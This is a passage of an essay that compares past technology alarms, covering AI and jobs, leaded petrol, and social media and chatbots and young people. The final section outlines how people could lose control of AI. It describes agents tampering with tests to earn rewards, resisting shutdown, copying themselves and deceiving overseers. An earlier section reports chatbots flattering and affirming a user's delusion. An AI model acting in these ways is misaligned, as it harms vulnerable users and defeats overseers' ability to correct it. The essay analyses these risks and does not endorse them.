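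That is almost the reverse of what happened with telephone operators, where existing workers lost the most and the next generation adapted. A switch to dial eliminated operators' jobs on a particular day, whereas a firm that adopts AI gradually can stop recruiting. Young people have more time to change direction, so the losses may be smaller. But they learn skilled work by starting with its simpler tasks, and a firm that gives those tasks to AI may later lack experienced staff.

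Call centres are a clearer case of an occupation in decline. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by the workforce data company Revelio Labs, puts worldwide employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Of 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the last eight were lower than a year earlier. In middle-income countries, call centre employment grew in step with other office work until ChatGPT appeared, then stalled or fell while other office work kept growing, so a general slump in office work can't explain the decline. Part of the decline might be due to customers solving their problems on a website or app without any AI.

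Only 10.8% of workers in middle-income countries who moved to other jobs went into better-paid fields such as technical support or software, where median pay rose by 7% to 13%. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs. Like the café jobs in the example, these kept people employed, but usually for less pay.

The decline is not universal. The Philippine outsourcing industry was still growing and employed about 1.9 million people in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). That total includes information technology and other office services, so it can grow while call centres shrink elsewhere. AI may even help the industry. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that companies can more easily hire workers abroad when AI removes language barriers. Call-centre jobs could then move from Manchester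 to Manila without changing the worldwide total.

The labour economist Guy Berger draws the same distinction as the 1966 commission in *Thoughts on AI's Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026* (2026). He is reasonably confident that AI will not cause persistent mass unemployment, but he expects it to push some workers into costly moves and lower wages, and the evidence so far fits that view.

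### Whether AI breaks the pattern

The most serious objection to relying on this history is that earlier machines could not do the new jobs people took instead. A dial exchange could not type a letter, so a young woman who would once have been an operator could become a typist. An AI system that can answer telephones may also be able to write the letters, keep the accounts and do whatever office task someone invents next. In that case machines would keep displacing workers, and new tasks would no longer make up for the lost work.

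The economist Wassily Leontief compared workers with horses in 1983. Railways kept horses in work, because the extra goods and passengers still needed carts and cabs at each end of the line. Later, engines could do nearly everything horses did. The number of horses and mules on American farms fell from more than 26 million around 1918 to about 3 million in 1960. Anyone who had predicted the horse's future from the whole of the nineteenth century would have been badly wrong.

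One reply is that people could still find work even if AI were better at everything. Suppose the best use of an AI system is designing medicines, which earns its owner $1,000 an hour, while answering telephones would earn $30. As long as such systems are scarce, the owner will leave the telephones to people. Economists call this comparative advantage. It guarantees that people will have something to do, but not that the work will pay enough to live on. If AI systems became so plentiful that one could answer telephones for $2 an hour, few employers would pay a person much more for the same work. People may also prefer a human nurse, teacher or musician, which would protect some jobs, though nobody knows how many.

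Berger raises a different problem with predictions that combine very rapid growth with mass unemployment. He asks what all the new capacity would be used for, since workers without wages can't buy much. Allen's account of early industrial Britain suggests it could go into further investment, which owners can fund from their profits while wages stagnate. But most people in Britain then had work, and wages eventually rose.

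*The Triple Revolution* made a similar argument about machines that could do almost anything, and it was wrong about the machines of 1964. Whether the argument is true of AI depends on what AI can do and how cheaply, which past employment figures can't show.

AI's effect on jobs also depends on how quickly employers adopt it. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) describes how AT&T took nearly a century to fully automate the work of its telephone operators, although inventors had devised mechanical switching in the 1880s. People who regard AI as a "normal technology" expect it to spread over decades too, while others expect much faster adoption. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI could eliminate about half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, a deadline that has not yet passed. Sam Altman of OpenAI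 has said he expected more displacement by now.

According to Fairlie and Wu, Andreessen argues that companies have used AI as an excuse for job cuts, because until December 2025 it was not good enough to do those jobs. If he is right, AI did not cause most of the earlier losses. But the reassuring employment figures from before 2026 would then also be weak evidence about what more capable systems will do.

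## Leaded petrol: a warning that was right and was overruled

People who feared machines were sometimes right about particular trades, but those who warned about leaded petrol were right about the public as a whole. In 1925 several leading American doctors warned that lead from car exhausts would slowly poison people who lived near traffic. The industry and the federal government calmed the alarm within about a year, and regulators didn't begin to remove the lead until almost half a century later.

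### How lead got into petrol

Fuel in the engines of the early 1920s often ignited too soon, which made a knocking noise and wasted power. In December 1921 Thomas Midgley's team at General Motors (GM) found that tetraethyl lead, a liquid lead compound, stopped the knock. *How a Classic Occupational Disease Became an International Public Health Disaster* (Kovarik, 2005) shows from company records that petrol blended with alcohol or benzene also resisted knocking. Midgley had promoted an alcohol blend to fellow engineers two months before the lead discovery. But a penny's worth of tetraethyl lead would treat a gallon of petrol, and in 1923 he calculated that it could earn about $36 million a year. It went on sale that February under the name "Ethyl", which left out the word "lead".

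The first warning about leaded petrol came before it went on sale. *A 'Gift of God'?* (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985) quotes an October 1922 letter in which the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the U.S. Public Health Service of "a serious menace to the public health". He expected lead dust to hang low over busy streets. The Surgeon General, who headed the service, asked the manufacturers about the danger. Midgley replied that nobody had done any experiments, but that the average street would probably have too little lead to detect.

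### The deaths of 1924

In late October 1924, five workers died within a week at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey that made tetraethyl lead. Another 35 of the 49 workers there had tremors, hallucinations and other severe symptoms. Workers at a DuPont plant called it "the House of the Butterflies" because poisoned men snatched at imaginary insects. Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, gives a total of 13 to 15 deaths at the industry's three plants, while Kovarik's figures add up to at least 19.

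Newspapers wrote about "looney gas", and New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned the sale of leaded petrol. The deaths were good evidence of danger in the factories but weak evidence of danger in the street. As Time pointed out that week, the men had handled the concentrated compound rather than breathed exhaust fumes, and treated petrol contained only about one part of the compound in a thousand.

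Some of the warnings were also lurid. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, told reporters that a faulty car on Fifth Avenue could cause "mania" among passers-by. He made a much better prediction later, in a speech on 21 April 1925 quoted in *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*. He said that lead poisoning would come on "so insidiously" that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed the danger.

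GM had already paid the U.S. Bureau of Mines to expose animals to exhaust fumes. The Ethyl Corporation, which GM and its partners had set up to sell the additive, had obtained a veto over publication. The day after the fifth death, the Bureau reported that the danger of lead building up in the streets was "seemingly remote". Alice Hamilton of Harvard, one of the country's top experts on lead, objected that the experimenters had kept the cages well ventilated and had not let dust accumulate.

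### The conference and Kehoe's rule

The Surgeon General called a conference in Washington on 20 May 1925. Frank Howard of the Ethyl Corporation described tetraethyl lead as an "apparent gift of God" that would save fuel at a time when many people expected oil to run out. Henderson compared lead to the serious infectious diseases. Hamilton granted that a company might control conditions in a factory, but asked, "how are you going to control the whole country?" A doctor who had treated the New Jersey workers wanted to keep leaded petrol off the market until someone proved it was not poisonous.

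Robert Kehoe, a physician whom GM had hired to investigate the factory poisonings, said the companies would stop selling leaded petrol at once if anyone could show an actual danger to the public. Until then, he said, people should judge it "solely on the basis of facts", and not on opinion. Nriagu (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, argues that this left critics to prove the danger while the public bore all of the risk.

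Most public health officials at the conference did not support a ban either. The president of the American Public Health Association said that statistics from the large cities did not justify one. Emery Hayhurst of the Ohio health department argued that if leaded petrol were dangerous, 27 months of sales should already have produced some poisonings. Few people knew that Hayhurst was also a paid consultant to the Ethyl Corporation.

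The corporation suspended sales that month while a committee of seven medical and scientific experts investigated. The committee studied 252 men in Ohio. It compared 77 drivers who had used leaded petrol for about two years with 36 who had used ordinary petrol, and 57 garage and filling station workers who handled leaded petrol with 21 who did not. The remaining 61 men worked in factories with heavy lead dust. The committee found some damaged red blood cells but no obvious lead poisoning among those who worked with leaded petrol.

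*Health Hazard Involved in the Retail Distribution and General Use* (Howell, Chesley and colleagues, 1926) found "no good grounds" for a ban on leaded petrol at the time. But it warned that widespread use might create very different conditions, and that even slight storage of lead in the body might eventually cause chronic disease. It urged the government to continue the research with public money.

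The government didn't do so. For the next 40 years the industry paid for nearly all the research on leaded petrol. Kehoe directed most of it while also serving as the Ethyl Corporation's medical director. Sales resumed in 1926, and filling stations put up signs announcing that Ethyl was back. *Ethyl Gas* (Sparks, 1926), in the communist *Daily Worker*, mocked the signs and remarked that this might not be such good news for garage workers. Ten years later, according to *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* (Needleman and Gee, 2013), the Federal Trade Commission ordered competitors to stop criticising the product, which it called "entirely safe".

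### Why the test could not find the harm

Lead accumulates in the body, mainly in bone, so a small daily dose can do harm after many years. The committee spent seven months studying men who had worked with leaded petrol for about two years, when few cars used it. Even a careful study could not show what would happen to people who grew up in a city full of such cars.

They therefore needed a forecast of future pollution, but the one they received was badly wrong. An industry researcher reported that about 70% of the lead stayed in a test engine, but while a new engine may retain lead for a while, it cannot do so indefinitely. Partly on the basis of this result, one committee member tentatively estimated that street air would contain 0.02 micrograms of lead per cubic metre. By the 1960s city air typically contained more than 1 microgram, at least 50 times the estimate.

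The committee also studied healthy working men for visible signs of illness, but children turned out to be the most vulnerable. If it had instead given the drivers intelligence tests, and leaded petrol had lowered their scores by an average of five points, it would have had roughly a four in ten chance of detecting the difference with only 77 men in one group and 36 in the other.

Kehoe's own research had a different flaw. He found lead in factory workers who did not handle the additive and concluded that lead was a normal part of the human body. When critics objected that everyone in the factory had been exposed, he tested people in a remote Mexican village and found lead in them too. But the villagers ate from pottery that contained lead. A comparison in which everyone has absorbed lead cannot show the full harm.

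Kehoe also defined lead poisoning by its obvious symptoms, which he believed did not appear in adults below about 80 micrograms of lead per decilitre (a tenth of a litre) of blood. Under that definition, someone with slight damage and no symptoms was not poisoned. He had promised to stop selling leaded petrol once someone showed it was dangerous, but his definition could miss the danger, and his employers paid for most of the testing. Nriagu notes that the tobacco and asbestos industries used similar defences.

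### Patterson and Needleman

The strongest challenge to Kehoe came from Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology. While measuring lead in meteorites to work out the age of the Earth, he found that lead from clothing, hair and the air kept contaminating his samples. He built an exceptionally clean laboratory, which let him measure the tiny natural amounts that other researchers had missed.

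In 1965 Patterson estimated that Americans carried up to 100 times as much lead as their preindustrial ancestors and were suffering "severe chronic lead insult", as Caltech recounts. He argued that Kehoe had confused "normal" with "typical", because a level of lead can be common without being natural or safe. Kehoe reviewed the paper and called Patterson "woefully ignorant", but recommended printing it so that others could demolish it. Ethyl representatives visited Patterson and, he said, tried to buy him off with research money. After the visit, he lost a long-standing contract with the Public Health Service.

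His measurements showed that people had absorbed a great deal of industrial lead, but not how much it harmed them. Many doctors still thought lead poisoning was a short-term illness they could easily treat, according to PBS's *The Man Who Warned the World About Lead*.

Herbert Needleman, a child psychiatrist, found a way to test this. Blood mainly reflects recent exposure to lead, but teeth show exposure over a longer period, so he and his colleagues collected milk teeth from more than 2,000 schoolchildren in two Massachusetts towns. In 1979 they reported on 58 children with high lead levels and 100 with low levels, none of whom had obvious lead poisoning. After allowing for differences such as parents' intelligence and social class, they found that the children with high levels scored about 4.5 points lower on an IQ test. Teachers, who did not know the lead levels, also described them as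 more distractible and disorganised.

The study could not show how much of the lead came from petrol, since old paint was another major source, and it might have missed some difference between the families. An Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) panel at first concluded that Needleman's studies "neither support nor refute" the claim that low or moderate exposure harms children, but the EPA eventually accepted his work. A scientist who had worked with the lead industry accused Needleman of manipulating his data, and in 1991 he faced a misconduct inquiry, which Kovarik traces to a law firm that represented Ethyl. The inquiry did not find him guilty of misconduct. Studies in other countries found similar effects, and they are better evidence of whether he was right than the accusations or the inquiry's outcome.

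### The phase-out

American regulators acted before Needleman's 1979 study. When the EPA proposed limits on lead in petrol in 1972, its staff had trouble finding scientists who would support them publicly, according to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation*. Ethyl and DuPont sued and won at first, but in 1976 a federal appeals court upheld the limits. The court rejected Kehoe's rule, holding that the law was meant to prevent harm and did not require proof that it had already occurred.

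Car makers had another reason to want unleaded petrol. To meet new pollution limits, they were fitting catalytic converters, which clean exhaust gases but stop working if the fuel contains lead. Without the converters, removing lead from petrol to protect children might have taken much longer.

Between 1976 and 1980 the amount of lead used in American petrol fell by half, and the average American's blood lead fell by 37%. Other sources of lead were declining too, but the close match between the two falls is strong evidence that much of the lead in people's blood had come from petrol. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in July 2021.

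### Estimates of the damage

In 2022 Michael McFarland, Matthew Hauer and Aaron Reuben estimated that childhood exposure to lead had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, or 2.6 points each on average. National blood surveys began only in the 1970s, so for earlier years they estimated exposure from the amount of leaded petrol sold. Their total also includes the effects of lead from paint, pipes and food cans.

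Worldwide estimates are less certain. The United Nations Environment Programme has credited the phase-out with preventing 1.2 million early deaths and 58 million crimes, and with benefits of $2.4 trillion a year. Such figures are largely extrapolated from a few countries. Even estimates of deaths from all sources of lead in 2019 range from about 0.9 million to 5.5 million. The crime figure is the most doubtful. In a 2022 meta-analysis, Anthony Higney and colleagues found publication bias in the research on lead and crime, and concluded that lead did not explain most of the fall in crime in countries such as the United States.

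The harm to children's intelligence is better established than any of these totals. If a pollutant lowers every child's IQ by 2.6 points, the number of children who score below 70 rises by nearly half, from about 23,000 per million to about 34,000.

### The charge of hysteria

Defenders of leaded petrol often described the alarm as emotional. In 1923, before most of the deaths, GM asked the Bureau of Mines to withhold progress reports because newspapers would probably print "scare headlines". In November 1924 the *New York Times* contrasted the "scientific" case for continuing production with the "sentimental" case against it. Frank Howard recalled in a 1960 interview that lead's presence in food and water had seemed to provide "an answer to the hysteria". As late as 2011, a blog post called *The great scare about lead* presented the danger as an invention of campaigners.

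These critics could have pointed to sensational newspaper stories and to Henderson's remark about Fifth Avenue. Such language might count as a sign of panic by the standards of Goode or of Weiss-Blatt and colleagues, but the warning about slow poisoning was still accurate.

### What people could have known in 1925

The warning deserves credit only for what the people who gave it had reason to believe at the time. The table separates that from what researchers discovered later.

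| Question | Evidence in 1925 |
|---|---|
| Does lead build up in the body and poison people? | Yes, from long experience in the lead trades |
| Can lead in everyday surroundings poison children? | Yes, doctors had described cases caused by paint since 1892 |
| Would leaded petrol release a great deal of lead? | Yes, about 50,000 tons a year if Americans bought 15 billion gallons |
| Were there other ways to stop knocking? | Yes, though their cost and supply were open to dispute |
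| How much lead would people absorb from traffic? | Unknown, and the committee's estimate was far too low |
| How much lead in the body is natural? | Unknown until Patterson's measurements in the 1960s |
| Does lead harm children who have no symptoms? | Not established until the 1970s and later |

Grace Burnham of the Workers' Health Bureau, a labour organisation, published the figure of 50,000 tons in 1925. It follows from about three grams of lead per gallon. By the early 1970s, the actual tonnage was at least four times as high. Hamilton and Henderson therefore had good reason to expect widespread exposure to a known poison, but they could not know how large a dose people would receive or what it would do to them.

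Their opponents reasonably objected to banning the petrol until someone proved it safe, because nobody can prove that a substance is completely harmless. As a compromise, the committee had proposed allowing sales while the government kept studying the effects at public expense. One of its members, C.-E. A. Winslow of Yale, also wanted an intensive search for less poisonous additives, but the final report left that out. The government carried out neither the studies nor the search, and in 1966 Kehoe was still telling the Senate that there was no evidence of danger to the public.

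## Social media and AI chatbots: two alarms about young people

*The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) argues that research on new media tends to arrive too late to be useful. Similarly, researchers established how leaded petrol harmed children about half a century after doctors first warned about it. Amy Orben, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, noticed how closely Mary Preston's worries about radio in 1941 resembled later worries about smartphones. Her account bears on two widespread fears today, that social media damages teenagers' mental health and that AI chatbots harm young people who confide in them or use them for homework.

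### Why the evidence comes late

Orben's cycle begins when a society starts to worry about a new technology, often because people believe that technology shapes them and that they have little control over it. Politicians take up the worry because it lets them defend children in public without tackling harder problems, such as inequality, and they leave scientists to find the answer. The scientists start almost from scratch because they have no shared theory for applying research on radio or television to the new medium. They first ask whether the technology as a whole harms children in general, and only later examine differences between children and types of content, and whether unhappy children simply use it more. Before they finish, a newer technology appears and the cycle restarts.

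In Grady and Castro's cycle, fear fades because people try the technology and find it useful, whereas in Orben's it fades because they find something else to worry about. If Orben is right, the fading of an old alarm is poor evidence that it was false, which weakens the second premise of the panic argument. She also expects someone to invent a seriously harmful technology sooner or later, and wants researchers to be able to recognise it quickly.

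She therefore advised them to study particular features instead of "screen time", to specify which young people and what period they mean, and to report how large an effect is. Orben and Matias (2025) go further in *Fixing the science of digital technology harms*, which begins with Molly Russell, a London schoolgirl who killed herself in 2017, aged 14. A coroner attributed her death to depression and "the negative effects of online content", while scientists were still debating whether such content harms young people.

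According to the University of Cambridge, Orben and Matias want public registers where people can report harms from technology, as they already report polluted rivers. They would also let governments start testing remedies on "minimum viable evidence" while research into causes continues. A panel of experts or members of the public would set the evidence threshold, which would be lowered if a company obstructed independent research.

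This proposal is nearly the reverse of Kehoe's rule, which let the makers of leaded petrol keep selling it until critics proved harm. But a lower threshold of proof would also let more false alarms through. A public register of harms from comic books would have filled up quickly in 1954, because Wertham alone could have submitted many reports. The proposal makes most sense for remedies that are easy to introduce and reverse, such as turning off autoplay for teenagers.

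### The dispute over social media

The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt made the best-known case that the harm is large in *The Anxious Generation* (2024). He argues that teenagers moved their social lives onto smartphones between about 2010 and 2015, and lost sleep, concentration and time with friends as a result. In a large American government survey, the share of 12- to 17-year-olds who had suffered a major depressive episode in the past year rose from 8% in 2010 to about 20% in 2021. Haidt points to similar trends in several other countries, especially among girls.

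*The Case Against Social Media*, published in Haidt's newsletter After Babel, adds testimony from parents, teachers and clinicians. It cites a 2025 survey in which 44% of parents named social media as the most negative influence on teenagers' mental health. Parents may well notice changes in mood and sleep that researchers miss, but they can't know how their children would have turned out without the technology. Parents in the 1930s gave similar testimony about crime serials.

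In 2019, Orben and Andrew Przybylski, who also studied violent video games, analysed surveys of more than 350,000 teenagers. They found that digital technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being, a correlation of about 0.06. Future reports that eating potatoes had nearly as strong a link with well-being. Haidt and the psychologist Jean Twenge objected that this average mixed girls with boys and social media with television. They put the correlation for girls and social media alone at 0.15 to 0.2. The potato comparison also shows less than it seems to, because a weak correlation can reflect a real cause even if another of the same size does not.

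Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, reviewed Haidt's book for *Nature* and wrote that science did not support its central claim. She thinks teenagers who are already struggling often use social media more, or differently, so their distress explains their use rather than the reverse. Haidt replies that nobody has offered another explanation that fits the timing in so many countries. But the international evidence is mixed. Matti Vuorre and Przybylski compared the spread of Facebook with well-being in 72 countries and found no sign that well-being fell as more people joined.

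Experiments can show which way causation runs. Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid American adults to leave Facebook for four weeks in 2018, and ran a larger trial with Facebook and Instagram before the 2020 election. Luca Braghieri and colleagues made use of Facebook's college-by-college rollout in the United States from 2004. Christopher Ferguson, the critic of research on violent games, combined 27 experiments. The table gives their results in standard deviations.

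| Study | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Allcott and colleagues, 2020 | Four weeks without Facebook | Well-being 0.09 higher |
| Allcott and colleagues, 2025 | Six weeks without Facebook, against one week | Emotional state 0.06 better |
| Allcott and colleagues, 2025 | Six weeks without Instagram, against one week | Emotional state 0.04 better |
| Braghieri and colleagues, 2022 | Colleges with Facebook, against those without | Mental health 0.085 worse |
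| Ferguson, 2024 | 27 experiments combined | 0.09, not clearly different from zero |

Haidt objects that Ferguson's average includes experiments that lasted only a few days, when people who have just quit may be in withdrawal. None of the four studies tested children. In a Danish trial of 89 families, children who cut their leisure screen time to three hours a week for two weeks behaved considerably better, according to their parents. But the parents knew which children had cut down, and the trial covered all screens, not just social media.

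Effects as small as those in the table could not explain most of the rise in depression. If depression follows a bell curve and 8% of teenagers start out above the threshold for a diagnosis, making everyone worse off by 0.09 standard deviations would raise that share to about 9.4%. Raising it to 20% would require a shift of about 0.56 standard deviations, six times as large.

Haidt's best reply is that these trials measure the wrong thing. A girl who gives up Instagram for a month while all her friends stay on it may become lonelier, although she might be happier if they all left together. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky, Orben and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, accept part of this objection. They warn against treating small or null trial results as proof that concerns are overstated, because social media may change whole societies in ways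 that a trial of individuals cannot detect. The college study partly answers the objection, since whole colleges gained Facebook at once and the effect was still small. But students in 2004 used Facebook on computers, without endless personalised video.

Some teenagers come to serious harm through what they see online, but the average effect on individual users seems to be small. Researchers still dispute whether social media caused much of the rise in depression, and whether young girls are far more vulnerable than the average suggests. In *From social media to artificial intelligence*, Mansfield, Ghai, Przybylski and colleagues (2025) write that research on AI should not repeat a "misunderstanding of social media harms", though Haidt would say that they are the ones who misunderstand those harms.

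### Bans and verdicts

Governments are acting while researchers still disagree. On 10 December 2025 Australia began requiring social media platforms to take reasonable steps to keep out children under 16, and in June 2026 the British government announced plans for a similar ban, according to Dazed's *Is a social media ban the answer?* (2026).

The Australian ban has had little effect so far. Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026) describes a survey of 136 teenagers aged 14 and 15, of whom 57 had lost an account but 105 had kept or created at least one. Their daily use was similar to that of another group the researchers surveyed in February 2024. CP24's *Australia teen social media ban has little impact* (2026) reports that an evaluation in June had also found little impact. These results show that the ban is easy to evade. They can't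 show whether teenagers would be happier with less social media, because most teenagers did not cut down.

American courts must decide whether such laws violate the right to free speech. In August 2025 the Supreme Court let Mississippi require age checks and parental consent for social media while a legal challenge to the law continued. Justice Brett Kavanaugh nevertheless thought that the law probably violated free speech rights, the ground on which the Court struck down California's restrictions on violent games in 2011.

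Lawyers can partly avoid that obstacle by suing over a product's design rather than its content. On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in the design of Instagram and YouTube, according to Politics and Rights Review's *Social Media Ban* (2026). The case concerned one young woman, and because it was a civil trial, the jurors had to decide only what was more likely than not. Their verdict does not show how many other users the platforms have harmed.

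### Deaths and delusions

Families have brought similar claims against the makers of AI chatbots. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a service where people talk to AI characters, over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. He had spent months in intimate conversation with one of the characters. The company argued that the chatbot's output was protected speech, but in May 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case on that ground.

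In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI. Their complaint quotes his conversations with ChatGPT at length and alleges that the chatbot discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him plan his death. OpenAI denied responsibility and said ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Both accounts could be accurate, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline in one reply and do harm in another.

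Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for users under 18 in November 2025. Two months later the company and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle her case and several others, so no jury decided whether the chatbots had contributed to the deaths. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). The company had also struggled to earn enough money, according to Harrison Dupré's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026), so its failure is weak evidence about how dangerous the product was.

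Other reports describe people whose delusions grew as they talked to a chatbot. The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard warned in 2023 that this might happen to people prone to psychosis. In one case the *New York Times* investigated in 2025, a Canadian recruiter called Allan Brooks spent about 300 hours in three weeks talking to ChatGPT and came to believe he had made a revolutionary mathematical discovery. He asked more than 50 times whether it was real, and ChatGPT kept answering that it was. He recovered after he asked a rival chatbot, which replied that the idea was almost certainly false. Brooks was in his forties, and many of the best-documented cases of delusion also involve adults.

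### How common the harm is

These cases are good evidence that chatbots have sometimes responded very badly to vulnerable people, but they don't show how often this happens. Suppose a million teenagers use a chatbot, and 10 in every 100,000 people their age kill themselves each year. About 100 of the users would kill themselves that year even if the chatbot influenced no one, and many of them would have recent chatbot conversations on their phones. Similarly, the copies of *Werther* found beside the dead didn't by themselves show that the novel had influenced those deaths.

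OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that would be 1.2 million and 560,000 people, respectively. These estimates include anyone who showed such signs, whether or not ChatGPT made them worse. Some may have sought help because of what it told them, but nobody has a reliable count of those people or of the people it made worse.

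Many teenagers could be at risk if the harm is real. In a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, an American charity, 72% of teenagers said they had tried an AI companion, and about a third had used one for social interaction or relationships.

Studies of companionship give a more favourable picture than the lawsuits. Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person, at least immediately afterwards. In a four-week trial of 981 adults by researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT most ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. But the researchers had not assigned people to heavy or light use, so loneliness may have led some of them to use it more.

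Chatbots built for mental health may do better than general ones. In a 2025 trial at Dartmouth College, 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder either used a therapy chatbot or went on a waiting list, and the chatbot group's symptoms improved more. Researchers monitored the conversations for signs of danger, a safeguard that teenagers using commercial chatbots can't count on.

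*The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), a November review of research on AI in education by Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford, describes two trials with students. In one, a well-being app improved students' resilience and sense of connection over six weeks, but had no significant effect on depression, anxiety or stress. In the other, 134 students either discussed their social dilemmas with an AI companion every day for two weeks or wrote a journal. All three versions of the companion made students more confident in social situations. The version that asked empathetic questions had the widest benefits, which suggests a companion's design matters.

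Both trials were short, and neither included children or compared companions of the kind named in the lawsuits. A small average benefit could also hide rare disasters. If a chatbot slightly improved the mood of 9,999 users and drove one to suicide, a trial with 134 people would almost certainly record only the benefit.

### Homework and the school bans

School districts have reversed their AI policies more than once. Los Angeles banned ChatGPT in December 2022, and New York blocked it on school devices the following month. By the next summer both districts were moving towards acceptance, as *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) recounts. In September 2026 both imposed restrictions again. Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students, and New York barred generative AI for students up to the eighth grade (about age 13). The New York policy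 affects nearly 600,000 children, according to *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use* (Klein, 2026).

Districts reversed the first bans before anyone had good evidence on learning, though the bans do look like a technopanic that soon passed. More evidence exists now, but little of it is about young children. The Stanford team's collection held 1,686 papers by the end of June 2026, and only 52 were strong enough to test cause and effect. Of the 28 newest studies of students, five took place in American schools, and most of the rest involved university students.

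The results depend partly on whether students use AI to learn or to avoid the work. In a Turkish high school, students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than students without one, but then scored 17% lower in an exam where no one had it. A version that gave hints written with teachers' help avoided most of that loss. In an American trial, 211 undergraduates studied an unfamiliar technical subject with or without AI. Those with AI knew more about the subject immediately afterwards and a week later. But students who had mainly used AI to draft their essays lost their advantage when they had to write alone.

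Another American study suggests that some students do avoid the work. After ChatGPT appeared, students on an online mathematics platform spent less time on problems they could easily paste into a chatbot than on problems with graphs. They then did relatively worse on the easily pasted kind in supervised tests.

The economist David Deming used to be pessimistic about AI in education but changed his mind after reading 75 studies. In *The education of an AI skeptic*, Deming (2026) counts 49 with broadly positive results, 16 mixed or null and 10 negative. He doubts that researchers are hiding many failures, because the proportion of positive results was about the same in the 14 studies known to have published their plans in advance. But with only 14 studies, the true proportion could be anywhere from about 35% to 87%. Another reason for caution is that an audit found serious flaws in earlier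 summaries of this research, all of which had concluded that AI helps (Barshay, 2026, *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings*).

Deming also describes a course at Brown University that supposedly banned AI. Students averaged 96% on a take-home exam and 49% on a supervised final. The exams may have differed in difficulty, but a gap this large suggests that many students ignored the ban. New York and Los Angeles may have the same problem, because schools can block chatbots in class but not at home. The cities' policies are a reasonable precaution for young children, about whom researchers know least, but nobody has shown that they will help children learn more.

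### A medium that answers back

Every reader of *Werther* read the same ending, and an editor can remove dangerous details from a report of a suicide before publication. But a chatbot writes a new reply to each user, so its maker cannot check every reply in advance. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, which lonely or deluded people are likely to have.

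A chatbot also adapts to its user. It may learn to please people in ways that are bad for them, because developers train it partly on which replies users prefer. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT too flattering. Unlike a novel, a chatbot can encourage a user's private delusion, but it can also detect signs that he is in trouble and urge him to call a doctor. Because replies vary so much between users, evidence about the average user is a weaker guide to the most vulnerable than it was for older media.

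Chatbots leave better evidence than earlier media did, because their conversations can be saved. Nobody can know what a boy in 1777 thought as he read *Werther*, and researchers had to wait until 2010 to compare Wertham's claims with his notes. Brooks kept his whole conversation with ChatGPT. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, used software to analyze 200 of ChatGPT's messages and found that more than 85% agreed unwaveringly with Brooks. With enough conversations, researchers could measure how often chatbots encourage delusions or self-harm, and whether new versions do so less often.

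But the companies hold most of these records, and users have good reason to want them kept private. Character.AI had more than 20 million monthly users, according to a court filing described in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). A coalition of state attorneys general alleged in the filing that the company had known its chatbots "posed serious safety risks". The stored chats could help test that allegation, but they also contain things children said in confidence, and the attorneys general warned that any sale of the company or its data would have to address privacy.

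## AI escaping human control: an alarm raised by its makers

Some of the loudest warnings that people may lose control of AI systems come from leaders and employees of the companies that build them. The makers of leaded petrol, by contrast, told the public that it was safe. Sceptics reply that those warning about AI overestimate their own technology or profit from frightening everyone else.

### How people could lose control

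Developers train an AI system by rewarding behaviour that scores well, rather than writing its goals into it line by line. Suppose a company trains an agent (an AI system that carries out long tasks on its own) to repair faulty software, and rewards it whenever the software passes a set of tests. The agent may learn to repair software, or it may learn to tamper with the tests, which earns the same reward. The developers may not find out which it has learned until it has a chance to cheat.

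Such an agent might also resist correction, even if nobody trained it to value its own survival. It can't finish a task once it's switched off, and it can finish more tasks with more money and computers. Almost any goal therefore gives it a reason to avoid shutdown and gather resources, a tendency researchers call instrumental convergence. Operators can unplug a weak agent, but they might not be able to shut down one that could copy itself to other computers or deceive the people watching it.

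Each step of this argument could fail. Training may usually produce the goal the developers wanted, a system may accept correction because they trained it to, and ordinary safeguards may stop a system that doesn't. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (June 2025) separates a system's ability to undermine control from its propensity to do so, since the danger requires both. It described the ability as growing but not yet sufficient for loss of control, and reported that experts disagreed about how likely such a loss was.

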